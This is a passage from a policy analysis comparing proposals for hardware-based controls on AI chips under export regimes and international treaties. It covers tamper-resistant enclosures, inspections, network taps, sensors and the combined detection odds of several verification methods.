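Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest American security rating for tamper-responsive hardware, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Neither maker publishes much about how its defences work, probably because physical protection is easier to defeat once an attacker understands it. An exporter can keep its designs secret too, but treaty partners can't. They lose less by being open, though, because the likeliest attackers are the member states, which, as Aarne and Petrie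 point out, would know the design anyway.

The needs of treaties and export controls conflict when the same chips serve both. Design plans that reassure a treaty partner could also help a company that bought smuggled chips defeat the controls. FlexHEG's designers are betting that they can make an enclosure that stays secure after its design is published. Published encryption methods have withstood public scrutiny for decades, but there is much less public research on strong enclosures.

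Petrie and Aarne note that controls built deep into an AI chip are harder for the owner to disable, but also harder for outsiders to audit. The thousands of small locks in Petrie's embedded off-switch would be a good defence against an unwilling buyer, but a treaty partner would have thousands of places to check for a hidden fault, in a chip whose maker keeps the rest of the design secret. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the controls in separate blocks of the chip and publishing only those blocks. Inspectors could then examine the controls without seeing the maker's trade secrets, though they would still have to trust the maker about the surrounding circuits.

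## Which setting each proposal has assumed

People who propose controls on AI chips usually have one of the two settings in mind, and their choice explains much of their disagreement about how strong the hardware must be. The main export designs come from RAND and from James Petrie. FlexHEG, the most detailed treaty design, began with two documents dated August 2024, a short memo titled *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* and a longer interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues titled *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The three-volume study followed in April 2025. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for ways to check a treaty without relying on the chip alone, as did Harack and colleagues.

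| Proposal | Setting | Assumed opponent | Strength asked of the hardware | What makes up for weaker hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, offline licensing and fixed set | Export | The chip's owner | Chips slow or disable themselves | The issuer can refuse licences |
| Petrie, firmware licence | Export | A company with software engineers | Withstands cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips | Random inspections, where possible |
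| Petrie, embedded off-switch | Mainly owners who never agreed | A secret project with about $1 billion, or in the ambitious version a state | Thousands of locks on each chip | Attackers must repeat the work on every chip |
| Chip Security Act | Licensed owners | A smuggler or dishonest owner | A reliable sign of diversion | Sellers' duty to report, and perhaps site visits |
| CNAS | Both | Anyone from a careful company to an open state | Rises in stages | Inspections |
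| O'Gara and colleagues | Both | Whoever has reason to break the rule in question | Tamper-proof against that opponent | Seals that inspectors can check |
| The flexHEG memo | Treaty | Any state | No way past the check without ruining the chip | Nothing |
| Petrie and colleagues, interim report | Treaty | Any state | Ideally unbreakable, otherwise too costly to break | Random inspections |
| Petrie and Aarne | Treaty | A covert state for checking, an open one for enforcement | Tamper-evident for checking, tamper-responsive for enforcement | Inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers |
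| Scher and Thiergart | Treaty | The most advanced states | Depends on how much access inspectors have | Physical access |
| Harack and colleagues | Treaty | A state with secrets to protect | Tamper-evident data centres | Sensors, devices outside the chip and a neutral data centre |
| Baker and colleagues | Treaty | A state determined to hide its cheating | More than current devices offer | Six largely independent approaches |

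The export designs make up for weak hardware mostly through measures the issuer can take remotely. The treaty proposals can also rely on people inside the other state's data centres. Yet the flexHEG memo, a treaty proposal, sets the strictest standard in the table.

### The flexHEG standard from 2024 to 2025

According to the memo, a government will impose safety rules on its own AI industry only if it is confident that "no credible efforts would be able to flout such rules". Otherwise it will worry about who gets ahead. Penalties might be pointless if a violation had already caused a catastrophe. The memo's first requirement was therefore that nobody could bypass the chip's checks, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without permanently ruining the chip. Governments could then do without chip registries, location tracking and human inspections.

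In effect, this treats every treaty partner as an unwilling buyer. Nobody visits, so the chip has to do everything itself, even with a dead battery. One option in the memo is a charge of nanothermite, a material that burns fast and very hot, with a circuit that ignites it and destroys the chip if the circuit loses power. Honest owners would lose chips too. If one battery in a thousand failed each year, a state with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them a year, worth about $3 million at $30,000 each.

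The interim report had the same ambition but included a fallback. Petrie and colleagues wanted chips that could withstand tampering by states, and ideally that nobody could defeat even with physical access. A "somewhat easier goal" was to make an attack cost more per chip than it was worth, and they suggested adding random inspections for greater assurance. A lock on an exported chip has to pass the same cost test. Petrie and colleagues wrote that they didn't yet know how much security was achievable, and that the answer would determine where flexHEG could be used. For example, if a treaty came before anyone had time to design a new chip, H100s might be modified after manufacture to make them tamper-evident.

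Alongside the report, a team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The team meant it as a starting point for other researchers, and it didn't have to meet all the security requirements.

By April 2025 the standard had changed more openly. In the first volume of the new study, Petrie and colleagues explained why they had relaxed the original vision, which they credited to David "davidad" Dalrymple. In that vision, the chip would enforce the agreed rules by itself, with no software bugs or physical weaknesses, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was.

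They gave several reasons why early versions couldn't work like that. A chip can't detect what its owner intends, so owners would have to share some information with an authority. Nobody could justify trusting the tamper protection as essentially flawless before the chips had been in wide use, so the chips would need occasional inspections. Inspectors would need a register of owners and locations, so early versions would require both the inspections and the registries that the memo had hoped to avoid.

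The second reason would hold even if the enclosure were unbreakable, because the other side couldn't know that and would want to inspect it. A design strong enough to stop a smuggler's customer could therefore still need inspectors before a rival government would rely on it.

Assessments of existing hardware had also become more pessimistic. In August 2024 the interim report called it unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures on the market. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, though they found the cost per device hard to estimate. They now asked for tamper evidence against a state acting covertly and tamper response against one acting openly. Their general test was that breaking the rules should lose an actor more than it gains "for most actors in most circumstances". That test is less reassuring for a treaty between two states, because both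 have national laboratories and may be exceptions.

Petrie and Aarne then proposed a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Its first project was a "best-effort" tamper-evident enclosure that data centres could add to the chips they already have. They thought it would take two to ten person-years of work and could be ready in one to three years. The project would draw on existing seals, locks and cameras, and outsiders would try to break the result. An enclosure that could stop a state from tampering openly might become a separate project, though they thought governments with classified knowledge of hardware security might be better placed to assess it. They gave ordinary tamper resistance a lower priority because AI companies would probably develop it anyway to protect their models.

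They also roughly estimate the most that owners would pay for the whole system. An extra 1% or 2% on costs might be acceptable in ordinary conditions, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support. For a $30,000 chip, that is $300 to $6,000, which has to cover both the guarantee processor and the enclosure.

### Inspectors in place of finished technology

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, who wrote their report at MIRI but gave its views as their own, ask readers to imagine that the most advanced states are trying to defeat each mechanism. They argue that access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, so this assumption doesn't necessarily require extremely tamper-proof chips.

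Inspectors could keep track of AI chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras, all with existing equipment. Checking the chips remotely would need new chips or an added processor, and a private key that the owner can't extract. A stolen key is much less useful if cameras cover the racks, because someone still has to get the chip out of the building. Both methods need a reliable count of the chips that factories have made.

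Their favoured way to rule out large training runs also shows how access changes the hardware. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data at full speed but give the group only a slow connection to everything else. Suppose the group may send 100 megabytes a second. Answering users' questions at 100,000 words a second would use less than 1% of that. Training a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3, would require the group to exchange a correction for every parameter at each step. At two bytes each, that is 810 gigabytes, which would take over two hours to send.

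This is nearly the same rule as RAND's fixed set. The RAND design has to build the limit into the chip and protect it from an owner who is free to open the chip, whereas under a treaty inspectors can look at the cables. Scher and Thiergart think the limit would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring, and that inspectors wouldn't have to see any of the owner's code.

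However, inspectors can't prevent the development of better training methods. If engineers learned to compress the corrections a thousandfold, each step would need only about eight seconds of communication, and the cables would still look exactly as declared. The limit would then have to come down, perhaps until it interfered with ordinary use.

Access also becomes expensive if the chips are spread out. Scher and Thiergart expect cheaters to divide a forbidden run among many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. A country with a million AI chips could have 200 such sites. Access does less to solve their third problem, proving that a test was run on the right AI model without revealing the model or the test. One side has to bring its secrets to a machine that the other side might control, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing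 chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

They present inspections as only a partial answer. Most of the approaches they cover would need years of research. Their scheme also includes export controls, because concentrating AI chips in fewer countries means fewer governments have to agree to the checks.

### Equipment outside the chip

Harack and colleagues addressed secrecy directly, assuming that AI is used for state secrets and that treaties cover even very sensitive uses of it. Their other pessimistic assumptions include efficient training across scattered sites and rapid progress in algorithms. Even so, they concluded in July 2025 that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could with about five years of serious effort.

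Their scheme leaves the AI chip largely alone:

1. Inspectors from the other state check that the building, machines and wiring match what the host has declared.
2. Sensors such as cameras, microphones and accelerometers watch for anyone interfering with the machines. They can't detect what the chips are computing, so the host gives away nothing by accepting them.
3. Network devices that both states have examined keep a record of the data passing between groups of chips. The record stays with the host. The other state receives only a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the data that reveals nothing about it but won't match if anyone changes it later.
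4. The host later takes its records to a neutral data centre that both states control. Agreed software checks that the records match the codes and that the work obeyed the rules, and reports little more than a yes or a no.

A cheat might have to defeat two network devices, one at the group of chips and one at the edge of the data centre, to falsify the record of data leaving the site. Harack and colleagues warn that this protection is much weaker if the cheat can physically reach the devices, so the scheme relies on the sensors and inspectors in the first two steps. They also warn that a host could hide messages in the last digits of numbers, which everyone else treats as noise.

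They compare this equipment with mechanisms inside the AI chip. On-chip mechanisms are closer to the computation and can be hard to tamper with, which helps against opponents with few resources. But manufacturers need years to get them into enough chips, and a rival state can't verify them without seeing chip firms' closely guarded trade secrets. Separate devices could use older, simpler chips that both states can examine. But a simple chip may also be easier to attack, even for relatively unsophisticated opponents. In a treaty, cameras around the device can make up for that. An exporter has no cameras in the buyer's building and doesn't need to let the buyer examine anything, so the complexity of an advanced chip helps the exporter.

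Harack and colleagues also ask how certain one state must be that the other is complying. They imagine a perfect checking system that covers 80% of a state's AI hardware, and ask how much the other state should worry about the remaining 20%. They treat this as a political question and point out that no treaty has ever been perfectly verifiable.

In the earlier example, a forbidden training run needs 400,000 chip-days. If the state has 100,000 chips and 20% are unchecked, those 20,000 chips could finish the run in 20 days, or in 10 if better algorithms halved the work. Stronger enclosures on the other 80,000 chips wouldn't change either figure, so negotiators in this position should work on coverage first. If only 0.5% of the chips, or 500, were unchecked, the original run would take 800 days, and the quality of the enclosures would matter much more.

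### Six ways to catch the same cheat

Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews to look at rules for very large uses of computing, meaning thousands of AI chips working for several months. They assumed a state determined to conceal its violations, and described six approaches:

1. Security features inside the AI chip record what it has run. This could give the clearest view, but the states may not trust the chip's supplier, and insecure chips might need replacing.
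2. Network taps outside the chip intercept data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work. FlexHEG is one version of this.
3. Sensors measure something like power use. Inspectors rerun samples of the declared work on secure machines and check that it accounts for all the computing the sensors imply.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
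6. Each state's intelligence agencies look for violations with their own methods.

Baker and colleagues call these approaches "largely independent" and think a full version of any one could verify compliance. If they are right, several mediocre checks can combine into a very good one. For example, if each of the six approaches has a 50% chance of detecting a particular violation, the chance that all six miss it is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%.

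But the approaches can also fail together. The second and third both need secure machines on which inspectors analyse the results, so a state that compromised those machines could defeat both. All three technical approaches depend on a device that the owner can't secretly alter, and if one laboratory technique could open every kind of enclosure without a trace, having three devices would help very little. A secret data centre would have no taps or sensors, so the technical checks would be only as good as the register of chips.

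The three approaches that rely on people also share a weakness, because they may all depend on the same engineer to report the violation, slip up in an interview or talk to a foreign spy. If a dozen loyal people do the work, all three approaches could find nothing.

The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. In every row except the last, each approach has a 50% chance of detecting the violation unless a shared weakness defeats it.

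| Assumption | Chance that all six miss | Chance that at least one notices |
|---|---|---|
| All six are independent | 1.6% | 98% |
| 30% chance that one flaw defeats all three technical approaches | 4.8% | 95% |
| As above, plus a separate 30% chance that loyal staff defeat the other three | 15% | 85% |
| The technical approaches don't work, and there is a 30% chance that loyal staff defeat the other three | 39% | 61% |
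| All six are independent, but each has only a 20% chance of noticing | 26% | 74% |

In the second row, a flaw shared by all the devices does limited damage, so weak hardware may be tolerable as long as the human sources are good and fail for different reasons. In the third row, both groups have a shared weakness, and the chance of missing the violation is over nine times as high as in the first row.

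By the earlier condition, a state that stands to gain nine times what it could lose is deterred only if it faces more than a 90% chance of being caught and punished. The checks in the first two rows meet that threshold if the other government always responds. Those in the third row, at 61%, deter a state only if its gain is less than about 1.6 times its loss.

The fourth row may be the closest to present conditions. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that states could probably get round the on-chip and off-chip approaches until research made substantial progress. They thought the human approaches could start sooner, but rated their effectiveness as unclear. Even with six approaches, they still listed tamper-proof server enclosures and on-chip protection against tampering among the problems for researchers.

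The treaty reports are also less independent of one another than they look. Onni Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report, the flexHEG documents and, with Aaron Scher and others, the report by Harack and colleagues. Gabriel Kulp worked on the RAND export designs, the workshop report by O'Gara and colleagues, and the report by Baker and colleagues. Shared authors may have made the terminology more consistent, but the reports' agreement that inspections can make up for weaker chips shouldn't count as several separate findings.

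### Proposals meant for both settings

CNAS said that the strength required depends on the opponent, and matched each stage of protection to a context. O'Gara and colleagues also covered domestic rules, export controls and treaties, but defined "tamper-proof" relative to the attackers who matter in each case. That definition is sensible, but engineers still need to know which attackers to plan for. O'Gara and colleagues warn that reusing an existing security component in one of these mechanisms would make it a bigger target, and that a successful attack on it could do more harm. Designers have many techniques against tampering, but nobody had yet tested them extensively on high-performance chips used for AI training.

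The flexHEG study describes a route from one setting to the other. Petrie and colleagues imagine that AI companies first improve chip security to protect their models, while American export rules reward data centres abroad that do the same. Governments then require the design for some uses, and after a serious incident, rival states adopt it for a treaty. The first versions might have little physical protection beyond locks, seals, cameras and a system that wipes the chip's start-up memory if sensors detect an intruder.

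The route starts with exports and uses the weakest hardware there, even though exports are where controls need to be strongest. Modest protection may be enough because the foreign owners are licensed. They are "validated end users", approved companies that accept security conditions in return for chips. One of the route's starting points was the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from January 2025 that the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would rescind. The Chip Security Act could create some of the same demand, though mainly for checks on where chips are.

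A design that did arrive this way would carry over the problems of commercial chip development. Aarne and Petrie point out that chip firms rush to beat their competitors, that commercial security usually assumes weaker attackers, and that buyers are poorly placed to judge it. They would accept existing technology as a "better-than-nothing" interim standard and expect an international body to replace it or examine it much more closely.

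Baker and colleagues suggest that if officials could verify how foreign owners use exported chips, the United States might not have to ban sales to whole countries, and American firms could earn more. This also assumes cooperative owners, because taps, sensors and interviews all require permission to enter the building. With an unwilling buyer, officials would have only the features inside the chip, intelligence work and perhaps a whistleblower, and the chip would have to make up for most of the missing checks.

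### What had been built by 2026

In April 2026 Ansari compared chip-control mechanisms with the situations in which governments might use them, and found that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. The on-chip metering needed for a cap on training still had no working prototype, while Nvidia's customers already use software that estimates where their chips are.

Commercial demand probably explains much of this gap. Nvidia has customers who need to satisfy export officials, but nobody is yet buying chips to prove they have kept a treaty. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. That date now looks too early for the version that counts operations.

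Work on treaties has continued, mostly on controls outside the chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* assumes an unforgeable power meter, which in a treaty would have to withstand tampering by a national laboratory. The 2025 retrofit project, with its seals, cameras and outside testers, would be a natural place to start building such a meter.
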